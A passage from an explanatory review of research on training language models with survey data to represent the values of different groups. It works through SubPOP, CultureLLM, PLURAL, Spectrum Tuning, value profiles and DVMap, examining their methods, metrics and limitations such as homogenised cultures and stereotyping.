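According to *Survey Response Generation* (2025), how closely a model matches individual people's answers also depends strongly on the method used to get the model's answers. SubPOP's results all come from one method, reading the probabilities of the first token. A fine-tuned model that had to reason in writing before choosing might do better or worse.

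### Flattened groups and caricatures

The simulated people in the World Values Survey studies were often too alike. A steered model can also caricature its group, and the two faults can occur together. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 expressed 99% approval of Joe Biden, which leaves out the Democrats who disapproved of him and makes the party look more uniform and more partisan than it was.

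SubPOP's loss counters this by penalising a model for neglecting minority answers within a group. The model trained on only the most common answers had a much larger error, which suggests that training on the full distributions helps. For a single question, SubPOP is a good but incomplete response to the objection, because the average error doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes make groups too uniform, too varied or too different from each other.

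The training also treats each question separately, so it doesn't teach the model which answers go together. Suppose 60% of a group approve of lying about the poem, and 60% of the same group say honesty matters more to them than kindness. A model could predict both figures perfectly without representing how many people hold both views, which could be anywhere from 20% to 60% of the group. Most people's answers are consistent if the share is 20%, but if it is 60%, everyone who puts honesty first also approves of the lie, which would need an explanation.

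A second gap is in predicting the answers of people who belong to several groups. SubPOP's prompts name one trait at a time, and combining a prediction for Republicans with one for Hispanic Americans does not give a prediction for Hispanic Republicans. Suh and colleagues list combinations of traits as an open question.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) defines groups much more narrowly, using a set of background answers. One of its prompts describes a 64-year-old woman in Germany who is extremely interested in politics, has no trust in political parties and places herself slightly right of centre. The model must predict how satisfied such people are with the German government. This leaves less room for stereotypes about women or Germans, but few respondents fit such a detailed description, so the distribution the model should match is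 less certain. The task is also easier in one respect, because distrust of parties is already a strong clue to someone's view of the government.

### Opinions and priorities

The main objection for pluralistic alignment is that a model can predict opinions without representing values. SubPOP's training polls cover podcasts, online shopping and technology companies as well as religion and race. A model could predict many of these answers from correlations between demographic traits and habits alone. Suh and colleagues want to help researchers try out a survey before running it and decide which groups to sample more heavily, and they don't claim that their models represent values.

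Even perfect predictions of answers to questions about values could miss people's priorities. A model could correctly predict that 80% of a group call honesty very important and that 80% say the same of kindness, without showing which matters more to them. Some polls do ask people to choose between two values, but a questionnaire can't cover every pair.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, in which 35 people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight in the top one, so people had to choose which statements to rate highest. Twelve language models ranked the same statements, and a program used the ranks to place the statements in the same columns. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperature settings, which control how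 random its output is.

The human sorts fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers call "empathic protection", "civic decency" and "liberty and accountability". The researchers compared each model's average ranking with the viewpoint it most resembled. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so no model closely matched any of the three.

The main measure compares the relations between statements, such as whether two statements tend to receive similar priority. The match was again weak, with a rank correlation of at most 0.18. But this measure is hard to interpret, because the relations for people come from differences between three viewpoints, while those for a model come from differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, which may be mostly noise. Two small Qwen models gave the same ranking in every run, so they had no differences to measure.

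When the researchers paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, the model's average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher one. If a new wording produces a nearly unrelated order, it is doubtful that the model has settled priorities to compare with anyone's. Some of the instability may arise because ranking 140 statements at once is an awkward task for a language model.

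The study shows that one can measure priorities separately from single answers, and that current models do poorly on this measure. It tested no model trained on survey data, so it leaves open whether a model trained to match single answers would also capture priorities. The obvious next step is to have Democrats and Republicans do the sort, have a SubPOP-trained model do it on behalf of each party, and see whether the model's rankings move towards those of the party it is answering for.

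As with the World Values Survey, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it writes. SubPOP's training changes the probabilities of answer letters, which may not change the advice the model writes when a Southerner asks about her friend's poem.

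## Turning survey answers into training examples

SubPOP trains a model directly on poll answers. Other researchers use survey answers to write new training text, such as paraphrased questions or whole pieces of advice. Training on PLURAL, the most careful of the resulting datasets, moves a model's advice closer to the values of particular countries, but the trained models still resemble one another far more than the countries do.

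### Fifty questions and their paraphrases

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on only 50 questions from the World Values Survey. They defined nine cultures by language and gave each a single answer to every question, based on the average in one or two countries. Jordan and Iraq stand for Arabic culture, for example, and a model trained on their average answers can't learn how much Iraqis disagree with one another.

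Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so GPT-4 reworded each question in five ways. A program then made two versions of each rewording by swapping in synonyms, which gave 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new questions, each with the original question's answer. A filter removed any whose embedding was too far from the original's. Fifty people with a good command of English rated how well a sample of the new questions kept the original meaning, and the average rating was 4.60 out of 5.

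Some errors remained. One of the paper's examples turns the goal of making one's parents "proud" into the goal of bringing them "vanity". The words are close in meaning, but "vanity" is a criticism rather than praise, a difference that embeddings often fail to capture. Someone who agreed with the original might well reject the new version, but the training data records agreement with both.

Fine-tuning cost about $6 per culture. The resulting models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average across 59 test sets, most of which tested detection of offensive, hateful or otherwise abusive text in the culture's language. Some tested spam detection, which has little to do with values, so higher scores on these tests are weak evidence that a model has learned a culture's values. Li and colleagues also used Gemini Pro to compare answers to 65 open questions, and it rated the fine-tuned model's answers higher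 for eight of the nine cultures. They consider their models' clear opinions a strength, whereas GPT-3.5 described several perspectives. Giving clear opinions may help with steerable pluralism, but it moves the models away from Overton pluralism.

### Did the models learn different cultures?

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated this training with newer models and ten cultures, then tested each culture's model on the texts of all ten. If a model learns something specifically Korean from Korean survey answers, the Korean model should do best on Korean texts.

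The researchers' distinctiveness score measures how close each culture's model comes to the best model on that culture's texts. Suppose the Korean model has an F1 of 0.30 on Korean texts, while the best of the ten models has 0.40. The Korean ratio is then 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and the score is the average of all ten ratios. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76, and the models showed no clear tendency to do best on their own culture. The researchers conclude that survey data alone tends to homogenise cultures.

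However, the score has a serious flaw, because a high value may mean either that the models specialised or that they hardly differ. If all ten models were identical, each would tie for best on its own culture, and the score would be a perfect 1. A low score does show that training on the matching culture often didn't help.

Adilazuarda and colleagues also found that part of the effect of survey training was unrelated to culture. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the share of unusable answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the instructions, fell from 21% to 11%, but the F1 score on offensive language dropped slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28.

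Training on survey answers also changed scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in subjects such as biology and mathematics. The same Llama model's F1 fell from 0.45 to 0.43 on average. The base version scored 0.35 before training, 0.20 after training on Turkish answers and 0.49 after training on Bengali ones, the lowest and highest results. The researchers call this interference with factual knowledge. Bengali opinions about family and religion seem unlikely to have taught the model academic subjects, so the changes probably reflect both how well each model kept to the answer format and what it knew.

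Their remedy was to add text that describes cultures. They tried Wikipedia articles and NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms, such as how to treat elders at a formal gathering. The table shows the distinctiveness scores:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
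| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Only the combination of the survey and NormAd raised the distinctiveness score for all three models, although the paper says that narratives "consistently" improve it. For Llama, that combination also raised F1 to 0.41 on offensive language and 0.50 on MMLU. Both F1 scores fell slightly for Qwen. Situations may help because, unlike a statement such as "family is very important", they show a model what a value implies in practice.

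Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, had a large model play both people in scenes adapted to a culture, then trained smaller models on the conversations and on notes about each speaker's intentions. They did not train on survey answers, but used 44 World Values Survey questions as the test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the answers of people in five countries fell from 0.60 to 0.51, but for Qwen2.5 7B it rose slightly. The test is not fully independent of the training data, because the prompts for the conversations included information from the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which its creators built from the same survey.

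### How PLURAL chooses questions and people

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns individual people's survey answers into requests for advice. The answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, with 156,658 respondents in 92 countries.

They first put questions that interviewers had asked as a set back together, which gave 59 groups. They then sorted the groups with a distinction from the psychologist Milton Rokeach:

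- Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing ("children should be obedient").
- Descriptive beliefs concern how the world is ("the election was rigged").
- Primitive beliefs are basic convictions about oneself and the universe, such as belief in God. The researchers also put personal practices here, such as attending religious services.

Only prescriptive beliefs directly specify what a model should recommend. Two researchers labelled the groups independently and agreed on 80% of them (kappa = 0.65). They kept the 35 groups that at least one of them had called prescriptive, restored six more after a second look and dropped the other 18, leaving 41. Dropping those groups is reasonable, but it loses some relevant information. Whether a woman believes in God, for example, may affect what advice she would want about her marriage.

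To limit costs, the released dataset covers 100 people in each of 20 countries. The researchers divided each country's population by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, and sampled from each of the 24 combinations in proportion to its size. If women over 60 with little schooling make up 6% of a country, about six of the 100 people belong to that group. In simulations with 10,000 draws per sample size, 100 people were enough to match each country's demographic mix closely.

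A sample can match a country's demographic mix and still misrepresent its opinions. If half of the population holds a view, the share who hold it in a random sample of 100 people can be ten percentage points too high or too low.

### One person's answers become a preference triplet

PLURAL's training examples are preference triplets, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. A language model writes them in two stages. In the first, it receives a respondent's demographic profile, one group of questions and the person's answers, and writes five triplets about different situations. This invented example comes from a respondent who said that friends are very important in her life and work is not very important:

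| Part | Text after the first stage |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My oldest friend is launching her poetry book on Friday evening, but my manager wants me to work late. What should I do? |
| Preferred response | Go to the launch. She will remember that you were there. |
| Dispreferred response | Work late. Your colleagues rely on you, and you can celebrate with her another day. |

The instructions require both responses to take a side and give a strong argument based on values, so a model that learns to prefer the first response should learn something about friendship and work, not just that good arguments beat bad ones. In the second stage, a model expands each short response into a full chatbot reply while keeping its position. The researchers picked models at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. All the text is in English.

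With 2,000 people, 41 groups and five triplets for each, the total should be 410,000, though the paper puts it at about 500,000.

The woman's survey answers don't include what she would do on Friday, so the language model has to fill that in. If she called both friends and work very important, it has to guess. The researchers read 50 triplets and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. They also found some cultural mistakes, such as a scenario about a cannabis shop in Japan, where cannabis is illegal.

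One of the published examples shows another fault. A Brazilian factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred reply advises against it "based on the position you've shared", although she hasn't shared one. The phrase probably comes from the second-stage prompt, which tells the model what position to maintain.

### Are the countries still recognisable?

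Agarwal and colleagues checked whether turning answers into advice had erased the differences between countries. They took 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe and trained a simple classifier to predict each person's country. The classifier was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% using the PLURAL data, compared with 20% for guessing.

For the second test, they averaged the differences between the embeddings of each person's preferred and dispreferred responses. Subtracting removes anything both responses share, such as the name of a city. It doesn't remove local details that appear mostly in preferred responses, and the model that wrote the triplets could have added such details because it knew each respondent's country. Some of the 78% may therefore come from the model's assumptions about Japan rather than from Japanese respondents'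 answers. To find out how much, one could generate triplets that keep each person's country but swap survey answers at random between people.

The researchers also compared the distances between people within each country in the survey and in PLURAL. The two sets of distances had nearly the same distribution, which suggests that the triplets didn't reduce each country to one type of person. This comparison doesn't show whether the people who were far apart in the survey were also far apart in PLURAL.

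### Direct preference optimization

To test whether a model could learn these values, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference triplets. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO doesn't require first training a second model to predict people's ratings.

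DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. It also keeps an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison, so that training rewards only the change. For one triplet, the loss is

−ln σ(β × [ln(p₁/r₁) − ln(p₂/r₂)])

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and dispreferred responses, and r₁ and r₂ are the original model's probabilities for the same responses. As in VISPA's probe, σ gives a probability. β controls how readily the model may depart from the original, and was 0.1 for PLURAL. Before training, p₁ = r₁ and p₂ = r₂, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of going to the book launch and halves that of working late, the bracket is ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.39, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

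This formula suits steering better than distributional pluralism. Suppose 60% of respondents prefer the advice to go to the launch and 40% prefer the advice to work late. The loss is lowest when σ(β × bracket) = 0.6, which requires a bracket of ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1 ≈ 4.05. The odds of writing the majority's reply then rise by a factor of e^4.05 ≈ 58. A model that started out equally likely to give either reply would end up giving the majority's reply about 98% of the time. A short training run may stop well before that point, but it still moves the model in that direction.

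### Testing the models on other cultural scores

The main test used GLOBE, which studied more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies and scored cultures on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and attitudes to hierarchy. The trained models answered 900 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to give bonuses by merit or equally. GPT-5 Mini placed each answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the averages with a country's GLOBE scores.

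Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India) compared with the original model. Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of those reductions was statistically significant. Adding the country's GLOBE scores to the prompt often didn't help either, though a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B might make better use of them. Training on PLURAL helped two Qwen models less, reducing the error for Brazil by 6.7% and 6.0%.

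Real survey answers seem to matter. Training on 5,000 triplets about India generated from invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while training on 5,000 triplets from PLURAL reduced it by 18.1%. Training also did not harm general knowledge, as the Brazilian model's MMLU accuracy was 63% before training and 64% after. The 63% is far above the 45% F1 that Adilazuarda and colleagues measured for the same original model. The two teams scored answers differently, which supports the suspicion that format accounts for some of the earlier "interference".

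The human evaluation also favored the PLURAL model. Participants from India, Brazil and Japan chose which of two replies to a dilemma was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They chose the PLURAL model over the original with an estimated probability of 0.66. The probability was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not significantly different from chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's preferences between chatbot replies, the PLURAL model won clearly in India (0.62) but not in Brazil (0.52).

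These probabilities would probably be lower for ordinary questions. The researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, to make any difference in values easy to see. Also, most of the Indian and Brazilian participants were men under 30.

### Five countries, nearly one model

The paper's most important limitation is that the five trained models were too alike. On GLOBE's scale, pairs of the five countries differ by an average of 0.494 points, but pairs of the trained models differ by an average of only 0.089, about 18% as much.

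Training for India reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943, which is still almost twice the typical difference between two countries. If another country's model differs from the Indian one by the average 0.089, its error on India's scores can be at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, which is 21% below the original model's. About three quarters of India's improvement would therefore remain if we used the wrong country's model. Much of what the models learned was apparently common to all five countries, perhaps because every triplet trained them to take a position. Testing each model against the other countries' scores would show how much was specific to one country.

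Agarwal and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the preferred responses and ignores the others, raised the retained variation to 30%, but that took two passes through the data. With one pass, as in the DPO run, it kept 23%, only five percentage points more than DPO. A second pass might have helped DPO too.

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, offer an explanation based on the data used in post-training, the training that follows initial training on text prediction. They used a language model to label 5.6 million items from common datasets by whether they had cultural content. The share of items that did was 65% in a dataset for initial training, 12% in one for instruction-following, 18% in one for preference training and under 1% in one for reasoning. In their view, post-training gives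 a model little practice in using what it has learned about cultures.

The contrast is probably exaggerated. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from the initial training data but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, and a longer text is more likely to mention something cultural. They also sampled the same number of documents from every language except English, so small languages make up a far larger share of the sample than they would of real training data. The near absence of culture from reasoning data is still believable, since that data is mostly mathematics.

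### Spectrum Tuning as a remedy

Post-training also narrows the range of answers a single model gives. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on tasks where people differ or many answers are valid. The models saw examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had to predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. So the instruction-tuned models could still learn from examples, but they were worse at departing from their usual answers to match those examples.

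Spectrum Tuning, a further training method from Sorensen's dissertation, often brought models closer to human distributions. It trains a base model on more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, poems and random draws of numbers. Each training text contains a task description followed by many outputs in random order. Only the outputs count toward the loss.

Suppose the description is "Answers from people in one town on whether to lie about a friend's bad poem", and the outputs are "yes", "no", "yes", "it depends" and so on. Before the first answer, the model does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the town's answers. If the next ten answers are all "no", it should raise the probability of "no". The training never marks any one answer as the best.

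The results below are averages over the three model families:

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from target distributions (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, from a description alone | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, with three examples as well | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Most of Spectrum Tuning's improvement over instruction-tuned models in the first row comes from starting with a base model. Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions better than base models in ten of 21 cases, equally well in ten and worse in one. Its advantage over base models is larger in the second row, because they often fail to follow a description without examples.

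The method also made models less overconfident about individuals. When Gemma predicted a person's World Values Survey answers, the instruction-tuned version's confidence was off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with less than one point after Spectrum Tuning. A chatbot with accurate confidence estimates could ask a user what she values when its confidence is low.

The narrowing also seems reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already gone through instruction tuning, the average divergence was again 0.069. But the resulting models are worse assistants. They generally score lower than instruction-tuned models on standard tests and often ignore requirements such as "in five words". The researchers think that giving the single best reply and covering the full range of replies may conflict so deeply that each needs its own model.

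Nobody has yet reported using Spectrum Tuning on PLURAL. The method might not solve PLURAL's problem, because a model can vary its answers to every question and still give the same mix for Japan as for Brazil. But PLURAL's question groups would suit the method, because each person's preferred responses could serve as the outputs, with the person's country in the description.

### Should a model repeat a view that others find unjust?

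Some survey respondents say that men should have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues write in their ethics statement that PLURAL faithfully generates text justifying that position, and that they leave it to others to decide what to do with controversial values. Li and colleagues explain their method with a similar question, whether men make better political leaders than women. Their model should answer "disagree" for English-speaking culture and "strongly agree" for Arabic culture.

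There is a serious argument for including such answers. If developers in the United States remove every opinion they consider wrong, their model represents other countries only where those countries agree with the developers. Researchers and policymakers also need to know what people think, especially on issues where they want to change people's minds.

The main counterargument is that majority support doesn't make a view just. The people who would lose from the advice may also be among those who disagree with the majority. An Iraqi woman who asks whether to stand for office gains nothing from a reply based on the average opinion in Iraq and Jordan. Training can also turn a 60% majority into near unanimity, as the DPO formula shows.

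Much of the disagreement depends on what the model is for. Accuracy is the right standard for a model that reports how many Iraqis think men make better leaders. But PLURAL trains models to recommend, and a recommendation needs reasons that would still hold if the poll numbers changed. It also matters whom the advice affects. A model can reasonably help a user who values her friends above her career live by that, but helping an employer hire men first would harm women who never took part in the conversation.

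PLURAL hardly changed the models' scores for gender equality. The researchers suggest that this dimension conflicts with norms from the original model's safety training. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as too few triplets about gender. Repeating the training on a base model, which has had no safety training, would help to test their explanation.

### Typical values and stereotypes

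A model can also misrepresent people without saying anything unjust. Agarwal and colleagues note that a model risks stereotyping a user if it assumes she holds the typical values of her country, while a model that ignores national differences fails to represent them. They don't say how much a model should infer from a user's country.

Their human evaluation can't detect it, because participants judge which reply is more *typical*. In one scenario about a family reunion, the PLURAL model suggested a WhatsApp group, and an Indian participant called this "quintessentially Indian". The suggestion may be useful, but it shows familiarity with Indian habits more than with Indian values. A reply based on a stereotype could win such a comparison for the same reason.

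One Japanese participant wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally care more about individual expression. One of the dilemmas asks whether to apply for a promotion in competition with colleagues. If a model advised this participant to hold back for the sake of harmony, its advice might reflect the values of Japanese society but not the participant's own. The researchers asked participants which reply fitted their own values, but left the results out of the paper because the sample was too small to represent a country. Those answers would still show how often the reply participants called typical was also the one they wanted for themselves.

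### Stated values and actual behaviour

Training on surveys also assumes that what people say they value is a good guide to what they do. Li and colleagues justify their use of the World Values Survey with a theory that attitudes and behaviour are consistent, while Adilazuarda and colleagues doubt that the survey can guide behaviour because attitudes and behaviour often differ. Both papers cite the same 1981 chapter by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna. The chapter is about when attitudes predict behaviour, and one of its conclusions is that they do so better when people formed them through direct experience. For example, someone who has had to decide what to tell a friend about a bad poem can probably predict her own honesty better than someone who has only been asked about honesty in an interview.

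Language models have a similar gap between the values they state and the choices they make. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues tested their models on dilemmas instead of survey questions. Their test comes closer to measuring behaviour, but advising someone to attend a book launch still requires no sacrifice from the model.

For a model that gives advice, behaviour isn't obviously a better training target than survey answers. Suppose a woman says that honesty matters greatly to her but usually tells her friends what they want to hear. A model that simulates her should predict that she would lie to a friend about a poem he wrote. If she asks for advice, she may want help living up to what she said, or she may have called honesty important only because it seemed like the right thing to tell an interviewer. Neither her survey answer nor her past behaviour shows which is true, so the model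 would have to ask her.

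## Representing individuals or demographic groups

When a person can't be asked about their values, developers can give a language model a record of that person's past judgements or, if they have no record, demographic facts such as age, country and religion. Two recent projects each use one of these sources. Written profiles inferred from past judgements usually predict new judgements better than demographics do, but they may describe the person wrongly. Demographics can be used without a record of past judgements, but people who share them often disagree.

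### Writing a value profile

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, represent a person by a short list of values that could explain her past judgements. One language model, the encoder, receives some of her ratings and lists values or beliefs she may hold. Its instructions allow it to speculate as long as the list is exhaustive. A second model, the decoder, receives this list and a new question, but none of the ratings, and assigns a probability to each possible answer.

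Suppose Mara has judged three acts. She thinks it is wrong to praise a present one dislikes, but acceptable to tell a colleague who asks that his talk was dull, and acceptable to keep quiet about a stranger's ugly jacket. The encoder might write: "Honesty matters more than comfort. People who ask for an opinion deserve a true one. Keeping quiet is not lying." The decoder must then predict what Mara thinks of telling a friend that her bad poem is good:

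| Answer | Probability without information about Mara | Probability with her profile |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Depends on the context | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Acceptable | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The researchers trained only the decoder, a version of Gemma 2 9B. Training the encoder too might have shifted the profiles toward wording that helps the decoder but misleads a human reader. They trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so it had to predict the judgements of people who were not in the training data.

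### Measuring usable information

To compare profiles with other descriptions of a person, the researchers trained a separate decoder for each kind of description, and one that received no description. They then measured how much each description reduced the average loss on new judgements:

usable information = average of −ln p₀ − average of −ln p₁

Here, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the decoder gives to the person's actual answer without and with the description, respectively. If Mara calls the lie wrong, the loss falls from −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92 to −ln 0.75 ≈ 0.29, a gain of 0.63. If she calls it acceptable, the loss rises from 1.05 to 2.30, so a misleading profile counts against the method. The information is called "usable" because the measure covers only what this decoder can use, and a stronger decoder might get more from the same profile.

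The table shows the results for the four large datasets, with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. "Past ratings" means that the decoder received up to 32 of the person's ratings directly (16 for DICES).

| Dataset | All demographics | Value profile | Past ratings | Share kept by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (one US opinion poll) | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech in online comments | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
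| DICES (toxicity in chatbot conversations) | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

The profiles therefore kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings. The highest figure is for ValuePrism, where the researchers treated each value, right or duty, rather than each person, as a "rater" whose judgements were the valences GPT-4 assigned. The encoder only had to work out, for example, that a rater who opposes many kinds of lie is "honesty", which is easier than summarising a person with several values.

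The past ratings also contained little information for a profile to keep. On OpinionQA, the decoder predicted 52.0% of answers correctly without a description, 60.3% with a profile, and 62.3% with the past ratings. So if prediction is the only aim, the ratings are the better input. Sorensen later used Spectrum Tuning to build a system that predicts individuals' judgements, and reports that it outperforms all earlier ones.

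The quality of a profile depends on the model that writes it. On DICES, predictions were worse with profiles written by two smaller Gemma models than with no description.

### Profiles against demographics

OpinionQA was the only dataset where demographics helped more than value profiles. Most of the demographic benefit came from politics, since political ideology alone provided 0.091 and party 0.069, whereas sex and education each provided 0.002 and region nothing. But ideology is more like a one-word value profile than a demographic fact such as age, because people who call themselves conservative have already summarised many of their own judgements. Profiles and demographics together provided 0.158, as much as the past ratings.

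Demographics were almost useless on the two toxicity datasets. Profiles also provided more information than demographics on the datasets of UK opinions and preferences between chatbot replies, but those datasets are so small that the differences may be due to chance.

Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to sort people into clusters. They took 100 random profiles and searched for the two, four or eight that predicted best when each person got the one that suited her ratings. A new person joins the cluster whose profile best predicts the ratings she has already given. The table compares the usable information from these clusters with that from the best single demographic trait:

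| Dataset | Best demographic trait | Two clusters | Four clusters | Eight clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.091 (ideology) | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| Hate speech | 0.010 (importance of religion) | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| DICES | 0.002 (country) | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.098 |

The clusters predicted better than the demographic trait on all three datasets, using no more groups than the trait has. This took four clusters on OpinionQA and the hate speech dataset, and two on DICES. The comparison gives the clusters an advantage, because the system uses a person's own ratings to choose their cluster but doesn't need ratings to place them in a demographic group. On OpinionQA, all the demographic traits combined (0.128) still predicted better than eight clusters.

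The clusters also show what people disagree about. On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the encoder received no demographic data. On DICES, the clusters mixed ages, genders, races and countries, and differed mainly in how much offensive language people tolerate.

Surprisingly, a profile chosen from eight shared ones predicted a person's DICES ratings at least as well as a profile written for that person alone (0.098 against 0.074). One explanation is that the system chooses the shared profile by checking it against the person's ratings, but doesn't check the individual profile that the encoder writes. Having the encoder write several individual profiles and keeping the one that best predicts the person's ratings might close the gap.

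### How DVMap selects its data

*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses much finer combinations of demographic traits than SubPOP, whose prompts name one trait at a time. Its data come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories, according to *WorldValuesBench* (2024). *DVMap* uses ten countries from different parts of the cultural map, including Egypt, Japan, Brazil and the United States, and describes each respondent by 11 attributes: country, sex, age group, marital status, parenthood, education, occupation, type of employer, income, religion and language.

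The training data cover 16 survey questions. The researchers classify only seven as values or principles, such as the importance of family or of making one's parents proud. Four concern opinions or beliefs, such as whether men make better political leaders, and five concern perceptions, such as how happy people are or how corrupt they think their country is. Predicting a perception correctly, such as a poor widow's unhappiness, does not amount to representing the person's values.

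The researchers then kept only what they call high-consensus data. If people with the same 11 attributes answered a question differently, the researchers discarded those people's answers to that question. They argue that such disagreement is noise from traits the survey did not record, and that removing it helps a model learn the link between demographics and values more precisely.

### Training on the remaining answers

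During training, the model receives a demographic description and a question. Its instructions tell it to relate the attributes to the question, weigh each option and then choose one. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model do this eight times and rewards each attempt that matches the survey answer. If two of the eight match, the average reward is 0.25. The two matching attempts are 0.75 above average, so training makes answers like them more likely, while the other six are 0.25 below and become less likely. (A small extra reward for the right format is left out here.)

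The reward is all-or-nothing, so an answer one step away from the correct one gets the same reward as the opposite answer. Qwen3-4B reached 47.9% accuracy with this reward, compared with 46.3% when near misses received partial credit.

### Unseen groups, countries and questions

The three main tests used demographic combinations, countries and questions that were not in the training data. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model:

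| Test | Test samples | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New demographic combinations in the same ten countries | 6,240 | 36.2% | 49.0% |
| Eight new countries, such as Nigeria, Iran and Vietnam | 7,973 | 36.9% | 48.4% |
| Seven new questions | 7,340 | 34.3% | 36.3% |

The result for new countries is encouraging, because the model did almost as well there as in the countries it had trained on. Larger models gained less, with accuracy in the new countries rising by 16.2 percentage points for the smallest Qwen3 model and by 5.3 for the 8-billion-parameter one. On new demographic combinations, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 (45.1%) and level with GPT-4o (48.5%). Current models might well do better than DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o without special training.

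Zhu and colleagues compare DVMap only with other language models, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy comes from demographics. A model can gain a lot of accuracy just by learning the usual answer to each of the 16 questions, such as that family is very important. DVMap needs a comparison with a simple table of common answers, like the one that beat every model in the study of synthetic users.

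The weak result on new questions suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the training questions. In the paper's breakdown by question, accuracy rose by 13.0 points for confidence in the courts, fell by 6.0 for trust in strangers, and changed by 0 to 3.2 points for the other five. Without the question about courts, the average change is zero. The training data included confidence in the police and trust in people one knows personally. Attitudes to the police probably predict attitudes to the courts well, but many people who trust their friends don't trust strangers.

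### Whom the consensus filter leaves out

Suppose three women share all 11 attributes. Two say that making their parents proud is a main goal in their lives, and the third disagrees. The filter removes all three answers, so the training data contains neither the third woman's view nor any sign that the group was divided.

The filter is more likely to discard answers from larger groups, even though the survey has more evidence about them. If each member of a group has an 80% chance of giving one answer and a 20% chance of giving another, two members agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but five members all agree with a probability of only 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.33.

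The filter can remove disagreement only between people who share a demographic profile. A person with a unique combination of attributes always passes, because there is no other answer to compare with theirs. Only about 32.8% of the samples shared a profile with another sample, so in roughly seven out of ten remaining cases the "consensus" is one person's answer, and the data don't show whether similar people would agree.

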